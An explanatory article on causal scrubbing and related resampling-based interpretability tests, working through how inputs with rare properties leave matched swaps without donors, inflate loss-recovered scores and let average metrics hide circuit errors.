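# The limits of resampling-based interpretability tests when a property is rare in the dataset

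## How a resampling test checks an explanation of a neural network

Resampling-based interpretability tests check an explanation of how a neural network works. An experimenter replaces some of the values inside the network with values that the same network produces on other inputs, then measures whether the network still behaves as it did. The explanation determines which replacements should make no difference. If one of those replacements damages performance, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, is a very thorough test of this kind. It takes every replacement value from a dataset, so few suitable values are available when an explanation depends on a property that is rare in that dataset.

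A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers, and each later part of the network calculates new numbers from earlier ones until it produces an output. The numbers that one part produces on one input are that part's activation. Training adjusts these calculations until the outputs are good, so engineers can build a network without knowing how it arrives at them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this, often by finding a circuit, which is a small set of parts and connections that carries out a particular task.

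Such an account can be plausible but wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, by Lawrence Chan and seven co-authors, argues that researchers had been checking their explanations ad hoc, so judging a result required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the behaviour. It aims for something closer to property-based testing in software, where a program generates test cases from a statement of what the code should do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to verify a circuit causally. The other is the interchange intervention, which copies an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another and compares the output with a prediction.

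### What counts as a hypothesis

A machine can only derive tests from a claim that leaves nothing vague. Redwood Research therefore states hypotheses in terms of computational graphs, diagrams in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries the result of one calculation into the next. A hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph G of the model, which must give exactly the model's results on every input in the dataset;
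- an interpretation graph I, whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?";
- a map c, which assigns each node of I to its own node of G. Wherever I has an arrow, G must have the corresponding arrow.

Researchers may redraw the model's graph, G, in any way that leaves its results unchanged, such as splitting a sum into its terms or merging several steps into one node. The hypothesis treats any node of G that the map does not reach as unimportant for the behaviour. The dataset includes the correct answers, and G usually includes the loss function, which measures how far an answer is from the correct one. The hypothesis must then explain why the model's average loss is as low as it is.

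The map only pairs nodes and gives no rule for reading the property off the activation. The test therefore checks whether inputs with the same value of the property are interchangeable at that point in the network, which is a weaker claim than that the activation represents the property. For example, the hypotheses that a node represents "greater than 3" and that it represents "3 or less" receive the same score because they sort the inputs into the same two groups.

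### Matched swaps and free swaps

Redwood Research explains the permitted replacements with a toy model. Each input consists of three numbers and a correct answer, True or False. Under the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, activation B represents whether the second number is, and the later activation D represents whether at least one of them is. Activation C also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis neither C nor the third number affects the behaviour.

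The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the answer True, and the first number exceeds 3 in each. If the hypothesis is right, A carries the same relevant information on both, so the experimenter can run the model on (5, 6, 7) while giving A the activation it had on (8, 0, 4). This is a matched swap, meaning that the replacement activation comes from an input with the same value of the claimed property. Which inputs match depends on the node. The input (1, 9, 2) matches (5, 6, 7) at D, because at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 in each, but not at A, because its first number is only 1.

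In a free swap, the replacement activation can come from any input in the dataset. C can be swapped this way because it is unimportant under the hypothesis. Free swaps also apply to single arrows. If A depends only on the first number and B only on the second, the second and third numbers that reach A can come from another input, and the first and third numbers that reach B can come from yet another. To keep track of these swaps, Redwood Research redraws the model as a tree in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. Replacing an activation then means changing the copies that feed into it.

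Older experiments mostly used an equivalent of the free swap and had nothing like the matched one. They removed a part of the network (an "ablation") and checked whether performance fell. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, that ablations suit claims about which components matter, but generally not claims about what information each component processes. Matched swaps can test the second kind of claim, but unlike free swaps, they depend on finding a suitable partner in the dataset.

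### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once. One run goes as follows:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its correct answer will score the run.
2. Start at the output and look at the nodes that lead directly into it.
3. For each important node among them, collect every input in the dataset that has the same value of the claimed property as the reference input, and draw one of these at random.
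4. For the unimportant nodes among them, draw one input at random from the whole dataset and take all their activations from it.
5. At each important node, treat the newly drawn input as the reference and repeat the procedure on the nodes that lead into it, until every path has reached the input.
6. Compute the output from the activations assembled in this way, and record the loss.

Averaging over many runs gives the scrubbed loss.

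The reference input changes in the fifth step, which is easy to miss. Suppose the run starts from (5, 6, 7). For D, the algorithm must draw an input on which at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3. If it draws (8, 0, 4), that becomes the reference input from there on. The input for A must have a first number above 3, but the input for B must now have a second number that is *not* above 3, even though the second number in the original reference input was 6. C receives its activation from a random input. D then receives three activations that may never have occurred together in an ordinary run. If the hypothesis is right, D should still represent "at least one is greater than 3", and the model should still answer True.

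To find matching inputs, Redwood Research's pseudocode goes through the dataset, keeps each input on which the interpretation node has the same value as on the reference input, and picks one of them uniformly at random. It never constructs a new input. The reference input always matches itself, so the list is never empty, but the reference input may be the only one on it.

Drawing inputs this way gives every input in the dataset the same probability of being chosen. Suppose the dataset holds N inputs and k of them share some value of the property. The reference input falls in that group with probability k/N, and the redraw then picks any given member with probability 1/k. Each input therefore has probability k/N × 1/k = 1/N, as if the algorithm had drawn it directly. The same argument applies at every further step back through the graph, so however deep the recursion goes, the inputs drawn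 for each important node have each property at the rate at which it occurs in the dataset. The draws are otherwise as random as the hypothesis and the data allow, which the paper describes as sampling from a maximum entropy distribution.

The unimportant nodes that lead into a given node share one random input. Separate samples would make the score depend on how the researcher drew the graph, for example on whether an attention layer is one node or a node for each of its heads. The algorithm also follows each path separately, so its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, a problem the authors acknowledged in discussion of the post.

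### Scrubbed loss and loss recovered

A scrubbed loss means little by itself, since losses differ from task to task. Redwood Research puts it on a scale between two reference points. One is the loss of the untouched model. The other is the shuffled loss, which results from randomly permuting the correct answers so that they no longer belong to the outputs they score:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) / (model's loss − shuffled loss) × 100%

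If the shuffled loss is 4.0, the model's own loss 0.2 and the scrubbed loss 1.15, the hypothesis recovers (1.15 − 4.0) / (0.2 − 4.0), or 75%. The result can fall below zero or rise above 100%, so it is not a true fraction. Zero percent corresponds to the shuffled loss, which is a weak baseline because shuffling a confident model's answers produces a higher loss than a model that ignores its input and gives every example the same calibrated odds. A hypothesis can therefore recover a fairly high percentage even when the scrubbed model does worse than one that ignores its input.

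The score is most informative when researchers use it to compare hypotheses. Redwood Research did this with induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". In a small model with two attention layers, the simple textbook account of the heads responsible recovered only 35% of the loss. Redwood then revised the hypothesis to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) instead of one, let more information through from the first layer, and give special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. On a second model, which classifies strings of parentheses, the scores ranged from 72% to 88%.

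Each of these percentages depends on both the hypothesis and the dataset. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats scores from tests of this type as averages over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and recommends that researchers declare both. In causal scrubbing, the dataset supplies both the reference inputs and the pool of replacements, so changing the dataset changes both distributions.

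### Why the authors resample

Simpler ways to disable a component include zero ablation, which sets its activation to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over the dataset. Redwood Research rejects both. It argues that researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activation carries no task-relevant information about the particular input. They seldom mean that the network ignores the component altogether, since feeding in enormous numbers would break almost any model. Resampling ablation tests the usual claim directly by replacing the activation with its value on another input from the dataset. The replacement has all the usual characteristics of the component's activations and lacks only the connection with the current input.

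Replacing a component's activations with zero or with their mean can push the model off distribution, into a state it does not reach on its ordinary inputs. If the activations lie on a ring, their mean falls in the middle, where there are no activations. Either replacement can also shift the measured performance for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Suppose a model gives larger answers when a component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes an irrelevant component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and seems to improve the model on data where it guesses too low.

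The last objection to using a constant is that it removes variation the model may rely on. Suppose a model normally uses components M1 and M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 is inactive. Zeroing M2 triggers the fallback, so performance holds up and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output on a different input, which is wrong but doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops.

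Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI respond to these complaints in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models in which most connections have zero weight and tested the resulting circuits by mean ablation. They argue that going off distribution matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant parts, and that it should then hurt performance far more often than help. Unpredictable effects should also make a circuit look worse on average, and seem unlikely to make it look better. To guard against the loss of variation, they also delete the circuit itself and confirm that performance collapses.

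The answer on the first two points is persuasive, at least as a defence against overrating a circuit. The safeguard is weaker, and Gao and colleagues say only that it reduces the problem. In the fallback example, a researcher who wrongly left M2 out of the circuit would delete M1 and M3, see performance collapse, and keep the wrong circuit. Gao and colleagues also report that free swaps alone were much harder to satisfy than mean ablation in early experiments, which suggests that the two procedures differ in practice as well as in principle.

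The result of a resampling test also depends on which inputs supply the replacement activations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits performed slightly better on the band of data they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. The paper therefore attributes it to the resampled activations rather than to any real specialisation of the circuits. No replacement rule is neutral, however, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special standing as a resting value for a component.

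### The limit

The main consequence of this dependence is that causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method, "can only propose tests that can be constructed using the data provided to it", as Chan and his co-authors wrote in their 2022 list of limitations. A hypothesis may imply that performance will survive a swap with any other input that has a certain property. If the dataset contains no other input with that property, the algorithm cannot make the swap, and that part of the hypothesis goes untested. They said that this happens in practice, and gave the example of a text that has one given first name in three specified places (tokens 12, 45 and 317) and one given last name in three others (tokens 13, 46 and 234). Even a very large collection of web text probably contains only one such sequence. They added that the problem goes away if the experimenter can produce matching inputs by some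 means other than filtering the dataset.

### How the method has fared

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight co-authors, wrote beneath the post that the biggest regret about the project was thinking the scores were easy to interpret. A score of 20% or 50% might mean that an explanation was basically wrong, or that it was mostly right but missed various minor factors, and Shlegeris could not say which. A score of 95% would have been reassuring, but the explanations they tested did not reach it.

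In a later review in the same discussion, Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin", but thought its core contribution had been negative results about interpretability. He said these results had led the team to abandon the field within months. Few others had built on the method. Shlegeris thought this was because it was laborious to implement, the research community had little interest in checking whether explanations are faithful, and causal scrubbing makes explanations look bad, "IMO because they actually are unimpressive". A reply listed some successes, all on toy or very small models. One was an account of how small networks do modular arithmetic, which held up quite well under a hand-written version of the test.

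Causal scrubbing nonetheless remains a standard, though papers cite it more often than they meet it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes it as a way to evaluate whether a hypothesised structure is enough to explain what a network does. Mean ablation also remains in use, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) relies on it for all its circuit evaluations.

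Gao and colleagues evaluated their circuits on both halves of the test. For the matched half, they reasoned that if a neuron exceeds some threshold exactly when a variable holds a string, then any ordinary value above the threshold should work equally well. They checked this by restricting each node in a circuit to two values. The circuits still worked on some tasks after this change, but not on others. They concluded that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and set passing the full test as a goal for future work.

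## What happens when few or no inputs share the property

A matched swap needs a donor, meaning an input with the same value of the claimed property as the reference input. In Redwood Research's pseudocode, the list of possible donors includes the reference input itself. If the list holds k inputs, the algorithm therefore picks the reference input with probability 1/k, and this self-swap puts back the same activation. With 500 inputs on the list, this happens on average once in 500 draws and hardly matters. With two, half the draws are self-swaps on average and the rest all use the same donor, so all the test's evidence about that value of the property comes from a single pair of inputs.

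When only one input has the property (k = 1), resampling can only replace its activation with itself, so the loss doesn't change. This counts in favour of the hypothesis, just as it would if another input's activation had left the loss unchanged, even though the run hasn't tested the hypothesis on that input.

The claim may still be true, but so many other claims would pass in the same way that the result is not useful evidence for it. Suppose only one text in the dataset mentions a lighthouse, and it is also the only one with a semicolon in its first line. The hypothesis that a node represents "mentions a lighthouse" and the hypothesis that it represents "has an early semicolon" allow the same swaps at that node and get the same score. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation of causal scrubbing, which cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated on the dataset. Unrelated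 features are very unlikely to be perfectly correlated when hundreds of inputs have the property, but when only one input has it, every other feature unique to that input is perfectly correlated with it.

An obvious fix is to remove the reference input from its own list. This works when k is 2 or more, and the draws stay balanced because the reference input is equally likely to be any member of its group, so the donor is too. When k is 1, removing the reference input leaves the list empty, and the experimenter can either exclude that input from the test or go back to the self-swap. Neither option produces any evidence about the input, but excluding it is more honest because it no longer counts as a success.

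### The overall share of self-swaps

It is easy to work out how often self-swaps occur at one node. Let the dataset hold N inputs, let the property take V distinct values on them, and let k(v) be the number of inputs with value v. The reference input has value v with probability k(v)/N, and the draw then returns that same input with probability 1/k(v). Adding up over all the values gives

P(self-swap) = Σ k(v)/N × 1/k(v) = Σ 1/N = V/N

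The group sizes cancel, so only the number of groups matters. The formula holds at every depth of the graph because each node's reference input is equally likely to be any input in the dataset.

In a dataset of 1,024 inputs where half have a given yes-or-no property, V is 2, so about 0.2% of swaps are self-swaps. Each input has 511 possible donors besides itself, and the test is about as thorough as a dataset of this size allows.

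If only one of the 1,024 inputs has the property, V is still 2 and the overall share of self-swaps is still 0.2%, but they are no longer spread evenly across the inputs. The one input with the property swaps with itself every time, while each of the others does so once in 1,023 draws. On average, half of all self-swaps land on that single input. V/N is the same as in the previous test and doesn't show this difference, so the group sizes are worth reporting as well.

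In the last case, every input has its own value of the property, so V equals N and every swap is a self-swap. If a hypothesis assigns such a property to every node and treats none as unimportant, the scrubbed model is the untouched model, and the loss recovered is 100%. One such hypothesis is "Each node represents the entire input". A reader summarizes it in the discussion of the original post as the null hypothesis, the state of knowing nothing about a model, in which everything matters. Redwood Research notes in its appendix that a researcher with no idea how a model works could instead propose that its inputs and outputs are unrelated, which would score 0%.

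Between these extremes, self-swaps reduce the measured damage from a wrong hypothesis. If a genuine swap raises the loss by the same average amount d in every group, the measured rise is only d × (1 − V/N). Suppose the 1,024 inputs fall into 512 pairs. Half of the swaps then do nothing, so a hypothesis that would recover 40% of the loss under genuine swaps appears to recover 70%. Dividing the measured damage by 1 − V/N corrects for this, at least when the damage is even across groups. When V equals N, the correction gives zero divided by zero, because every swap is a self-swap and the test provides no evidence about the hypothesis.

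### One name in six places

Redwood Research's example of an untestable claim involves a text with one first name and one last name, each appearing at three fixed positions. Matching texts are rare even if both names are common, because a text must satisfy all six conditions, and each condition removes most of the remaining candidates.

The table below shows how many texts in a collection of ten billion remain as the six conditions are applied in turn. The frequencies are invented but meant to be generous. They reflect that a text that names someone once will probably do so again, and that a last name often follows a first name.

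| Condition | Assumed share of the remaining texts | Expected texts left |
|---|---|---|
| First name at token 12 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Last name at token 13 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| First name at token 45 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Last name at token 46 | 1 in 2 | 50 |
| Last name at token 234 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| First name at token 317 | 1 in 100 | 0.005 |

On these assumptions, a researcher would need about two trillion texts to expect one donor. If each name instead appeared independently once in 10,000 tokens, the expected number of donors among ten billion texts would be 10⁻¹⁴. In practice, the second match is most likely to be a copy of the same article, and swapping in the activation from an exact copy tests no more than swapping an activation with itself.

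More data helps little when texts must meet many conditions. If each of m conditions holds for a share p of the remaining texts, the expected number of matches is N × pᵐ, which shrinks exponentially as conditions are added. With ten billion texts and p = 1/100, five conditions leave one expected match and six leave 0.01. Even if half of the remaining texts satisfy each condition, 34 conditions leave less than one expected match. A collection a thousand times larger would allow only about ten more of these conditions, or one or two more of the 1-in-100 kind. A full description of the information in one activation can easily include this many conditions. A single condition can cause the same problem if it requires an exact match on a continuous property, since hardly any two inputs have exactly the same value.

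### Rare combinations of common parts

However, the run can still change after a self-swap at one node, because the algorithm goes on to the nodes that lead into it, and each of these has its own property and its own list of donors. A hypothesis that specifies how the model assembles a rare combination can therefore be testable even if only one input has that combination.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* studies the method on small artificial graphs whose workings are known in advance. In one experiment, the graph adds up four digits, two at a time, and the researchers tested 24 hypotheses about the order of the additions. The correct order got a scrubbed loss of zero, and the loss rose as hypotheses got more of the steps wrong.

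Suppose the dataset for this task held each of the 10,000 possible arrays once. The total can then take 37 values. It is 18 for 670 arrays, but 36 only for 9, 9, 9, 9, so at the node that holds the total, this array can only swap with itself. Now suppose that the graph starts by adding the first two digits, while under a wrong hypothesis it starts by adding the first and the third. For that earlier node, the algorithm must use one of the 100 arrays with a 9 in first and third place. Their second digit can be anything, so in nine cases out of ten the node computes a sum other than 18, the total comes out wrong, and the loss rises. The test therefore catches the error even though no other array has the same total.

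The same can happen with the names. If six separate nodes each represent one name at one position, and each name occurs there in 1 text in 10,000, every node has about a million possible donors among ten billion texts. The later node that combines them then receives inputs from six texts that together have all the required names in the required places, although no single text in the dataset does.

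This works only if the model keeps the six pieces separate at some stage and the researcher knows where. It also produces mixtures that no ordinary text would cause. Redwood Research mentions this problem in explaining why it doesn't draw a separate random input for every unimportant node. It wants the combined inputs to be "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations found in the training data, but is unsure which of these matter. If performance falls after such a swap, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the model may just be handling an odd mixture badly.

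### How much a hypothesis exposes to testing

A result in Redwood Research's appendix quantifies how much freedom a hypothesis gives the algorithm. It uses the entropy of the combination of inputs that the algorithm draws, which measures in bits how widely that combination varies from run to run. A uniform choice among 2ᵇ options has an entropy of b bits.

The algorithm's draws have the highest entropy possible while the values feeding into each node of the interpretation keep their ordinary joint distribution. The appendix proves this by moving through the graph from the output back towards the inputs. At each node, once its value is fixed, the algorithm draws what lies behind it independently of everything else, and this independence makes the joint entropy as large as it can be. A formula follows, under the modest heading "Fun Fact 3":

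entropy of the scrubbed inputs = entropy of the interpretation's output + Σ (information lost at each node)

The information lost at a node is the joint entropy of its inputs minus the entropy of its output. The loss is zero if the node passes everything on, and large if it reduces a whole sentence to yes or no.

For a node that computes its property directly from the input, the loss has a simple relation to the lists of donors. If the N inputs are all different and equally likely, log₂ N bits go in. What comes out has an entropy of Σ k(v)/N × log₂(N/k(v)). The difference is

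information lost = Σ k(v)/N × log₂ k(v)

which is the average, over all reference inputs, of the logarithm of the number of inputs on the list. An input with no partner contributes log₂ 1, or zero. With 1,024 inputs, the evenly divided property loses 9 bits and the property unique to every input loses none. An unimportant node, which can take its activation from anywhere, loses the full 10.

Each additional bit of entropy doubles the effective number of input combinations on which performance should be preserved if the hypothesis is right. A hypothesis with more entropy can fail in more ways, so a good score is stronger evidence for it. In a comment beneath *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris describes causal scrubbing as computing a "particularly aggressive prediction" from a hypothesis, and regrets having presented it as a test of the hypothesis itself. A prediction can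 be true even if the hypothesis it came from is false. For example, when every input is swapped with itself, the prediction is only that the model's behavior won't change.

The appendix also suggests giving each hypothesis a budget for how much it may reduce the entropy, as a way to reward specific explanations. Redwood Research presents this as an unfinished proposal, and rare properties expose a weakness in it. A property that only one of the 1,024 inputs has would use only about 0.01 bits of the budget, compared with 1 bit for an evenly divided property, because nearly all the inputs remain interchangeable. For about 0.11 bits, a researcher could give each of the ten most awkward inputs a value of its own, which would protect them from every matched swap at that node. Total entropy measures how much a hypothesis exposes to testing overall, so it can be high even when particular inputs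 are left out of the test.

As another safeguard, the appendix proposes having an adversary add details to a hypothesis to change its score. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if the original and the addition both permit it. This can uncover a harmful correlation that the original left out, but it makes donors scarcer. If the original property has 20 values and the adversary adds an unrelated property with 20 values, the 1,024 inputs may fall into as many as 400 groups, averaging fewer than three inputs each. As a related check, Shlegeris suggests looking for the permitted set of swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst. At a node where an input has no partner, the only permitted swap is with itself.

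### Swaps that need no partner

Free swaps don't run short of donors, because any other input can serve as one, however strange the reference input is. Redwood Research's appendix gives an unimportant node a property with a single value that every input shares. V is then 1, the list holds all N inputs, and only one swap in N is a self-swap.

Many tests of circuits consist entirely of replacements like this. The researcher keeps the activations inside the circuit, replaces everything outside it, and checks whether the model still does the task. For the language-model experiments in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers kept a chosen subset of components in two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and gave every other component its activation from another example of the same task. They scored a circuit S by comparing the model's predictions for the next token before and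 after:

faithfulness = 1 − KL(S) / KL(∅)

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(S) is the average distance from the untouched model's predictions when only the components in S keep their own activations, and KL(∅) is the average distance when none do. The procedure doesn't require the two examples to share any property.

Mean ablation doesn't need a donor for each run because it uses the same precomputed average for every input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* evaluates circuits for subject-verb agreement on only 40 held-out pairs of sentences per task. It measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, scaled so that the whole model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0. A perfect circuit would score 1 when everything else is ablated and 0 when only the circuit is ablated. Circuits of about 200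 neurons came close to both scores.

These tests differ in where their replacement values come from, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* lists this reference distribution among the choices that researchers often leave implicit. The choice matters because a replacement only removes information that differs between the donor and the reference input. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI saw this in a task where a model reads Python code and has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each test item is a pair of prompts with different answers. The two prompts use the same variable name, which changes from pair to pair. When they took replacement activations from the other prompt in the pair, the components that copy the variable's name received the same name back, so the method missed that part of the circuit completely. Circuits found this way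 reached good scores much more easily than circuits found with mean ablation, but Gao and colleagues found them unsatisfying on inspection.

### What a part represents

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* validates its circuits mainly by mean-ablating everything outside them. Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code, with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero, and wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a target, usually 0.15, with every other node fixed at its average over the training data. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

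One of the circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. According to the paper, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which type it is, and an attention head carries the type forward to the end of the string. The ablation result shows that these 12 nodes are enough for the task, but the result would be the same if the neuron that registers the type also registered something else, or if the researchers had mislabelled the neurons. To test that neuron's label, the researchers could replace its activation with the one from another string that has the same type of quotation mark. This matched swap is easy here because both types are common. If some type of string occurred only once in the data, the researchers could still mean-ablate everything outside the circuit and run the model on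 that string, but they would have no donor for testing the label.

Besides ablation, Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three simpler-looking circuits, partly checking their descriptions of the nodes by replacing activations by hand. Their broader check restricts every node to two values. It needs no donors because those values start as the averages of the node's activations above and below a threshold. Rarity can still undermine this check, because if only one input takes a node above the threshold, the upper average is that input's own activation, and the replacement changes nothing unless later tuning shifts the value. Some nodes also had more than two meaningful levels. For example, one that tracks nested lists distinguished between being outside a list, inside one, and inside a list within a list.

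Gao and colleagues acknowledge how far this falls short of causal scrubbing. They report only "some signs of life" on the matched half of the test, and they describe replacing a node with its mean as strictly weaker than the free half, which allows any value from the training data.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication on two-layer models trained on simple stories, suggests that the gap can be serious. The paper extracts a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" after a name, then does the same for a nonsense version of the task, in which the "correct" next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to solve the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real task. Pruning had apparently built a mechanism that the original model had no reason to contain.

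Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. In one circuit, a node that responded to male names in the original model responded to female names after pruning. In another, a node distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Each of these circuits did well at its task with everything else ablated. The results show that a circuit can pass this type of test even though its nodes behave differently in the intact model. They don't show that the OpenAI circuits have the same fault, because the author used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits in these models, and acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones.

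The replication's data also had a gap. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and has to supply the pronoun for the first name. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so "match the first name" and "take the opposite of the second name" always gave the same answer. The original model chose correctly on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it must have been relying on the first name. Across 100 pruning runs, 77 circuits reached the target loss, but many of these almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the two names had the same gender. Matched swaps on the pruning prompts could not have separated the two rules, because both rules sort those prompts into the same two groups. Freely swapping only the second name could have separated them, because it would sometimes have produced prompts with two names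 of the same gender.

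## How an average score hides errors about rare inputs

A false claim about a rare property can pass the test even when there are enough donors for genuine swaps, because the scrubbed loss is an average over the whole dataset. Let p(v) be the share of inputs with value v of the property. Let d(v) be the damage, meaning the average amount by which the swaps raise the loss when the reference input has that value. Then

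rise in average loss = Σ p(v) × d(v)

Suppose a hypothesis is wrong only about inputs with a certain property, which make up one in a thousand, and the swaps raise the loss on those inputs by 2. This is a serious error: with the usual logarithmic loss, it typically cuts the probability that the model gives to the correct answer by a factor of about seven. But the average loss rises by only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. If the shuffled loss is 4.0 and the model's own loss is 0.2, the loss recovered falls by about 0.05 percentage points. Redwood Research's hypotheses fell short of 100% by between 12 and 65 points, so such a small gap would give a researcher no reason to look further.

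### How many runs it takes

Random variation makes such a small rise hard to detect at all. The loss differs from run to run, depending on which inputs the algorithm draws. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.8, which is about what Redwood Research's standard errors for its parenthesis classifier imply. The standard error of an average over n runs is then 1.8/√n, and for the rise of 0.002 to equal two standard errors, the researcher needs

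n = (2 × 1.8 / 0.002)² = 3,240,000 runs

Even then, the measured rise would be less than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the rise in 80% of tests would take about 6.5 million runs. A test with 2,000 runs would draw two reference inputs with the property on average, and would draw none with probability 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.135.

Drawing reference inputs only from those with the property takes far fewer runs. The rise to detect is then 2 instead of 0.002. If the spread within the group is also 1.8, four runs are enough, since (2 × 1.8 / 2)² is 3.24. The researcher can still get the overall average by testing each group separately and weighting the results by frequency.

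This only works if the dataset has enough inputs with the property to swap with one another. If one input in 1,000 has the property, a dataset of 100,000 contains 100 such inputs, but a dataset of 2,000 contains only two, and extra runs would just repeat the one swap between them.

Choosing a reference input with the rare property only controls the nodes that lead directly into the output. In Redwood Research's toy model, node A represents whether the first number is above 3, and node D represents whether at least one of the first two numbers is. Suppose that first numbers above 3 are rare but second numbers above 3 are common. Even if the reference input has a first number above 3, A may not be tested on such an input, because the algorithm first draws a new input that only has to match the reference at D. Most of the inputs that match will do so because of their second number. The researcher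 would also have to restrict the draw at D to inputs whose first number is above 3.

When a test finds no effect in a subgroup, it helps to know how large an effect it could have missed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this for its comparison of circuits found on common and rare tokens. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own frequency band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

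### Failures behind good averages

A published circuit's worst errors can be much larger than its average error. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three circuits by replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from another input, the donor. For each task, they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 donors and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. One circuit was for indirect object identification (IOI), where a model reads that two people went somewhere and one of them gave something away, then has to name the recipient. Its average divergence was 5.15, but the worst pair reached 14.64, more than five standard deviations above the average.

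The worst pairs often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. The dataset picks the object uniformly from a list of eight, so each appears in about an eighth of the sentences. An average can therefore hide a pattern even in a fairly large group of inputs. The circuit for a third task, choosing a later year than the one given, did better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

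Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples it takes to bound the divergence on most inputs. With 1,049 independent samples, the samples' 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 99th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.05 percentage points and 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples. This is far fewer than three million because the researcher no longer has to detect a tiny change in an average. However, the bound doesn't cover the worst 0.1% of cases, which could include every input with a property as rare as the one in the example above. Reusing inputs also helps less than running the same number of independent samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had a million pairs, but counted them as only 1,000 independent samples in the formula because the pairs shared the same inputs.

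Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a similar spread for the IOI circuit under mean ablation. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one the circuit recovered. The original evaluation reported an average of 87%, but the middle half of individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller et al. warn that a circuit can look faithful because prompts far above 100% offset others below zero, and recommend reporting both the average and the worst case.

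The worst scores can also be misleading. When the model barely prefers one name, dividing by that preference can turn a small difference into an enormous percentage. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that scores still fluctuated greatly when each input had its own circuit, so the variation can't all come from fitting one circuit to many inputs. A pattern among several inputs with bad scores, such as those with romantic objects, is better evidence of a missing mechanism than one extreme score.

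The frequency calculation also applies to the search for circuits, since common methods score each connection by its average effect over the dataset and keep the highest-scoring ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) searched for a single circuit in mixtures of two tasks, sequence completion and indirect object identification (IOI). In GPT-2, a circuit found using only sequence-completion examples performed worse on IOI than no circuit at all. When IOI made up 30% of the examples, the circuit recovered 88% of the score of one found on IOI alone, and at 40% it did equally well. The mixture changed in steps of ten percentage points, so the experiment didn't test mechanisms used on only one example in a thousand.

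A circuit found on one variant of a task can score much lower on another. In one task, the prompt lists the objects in eight boxes, and the model has to identify what is in one of them. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If 1% of the questions in a test set were about the eighth object and the rest were about the first, the average score would still be 0.92.

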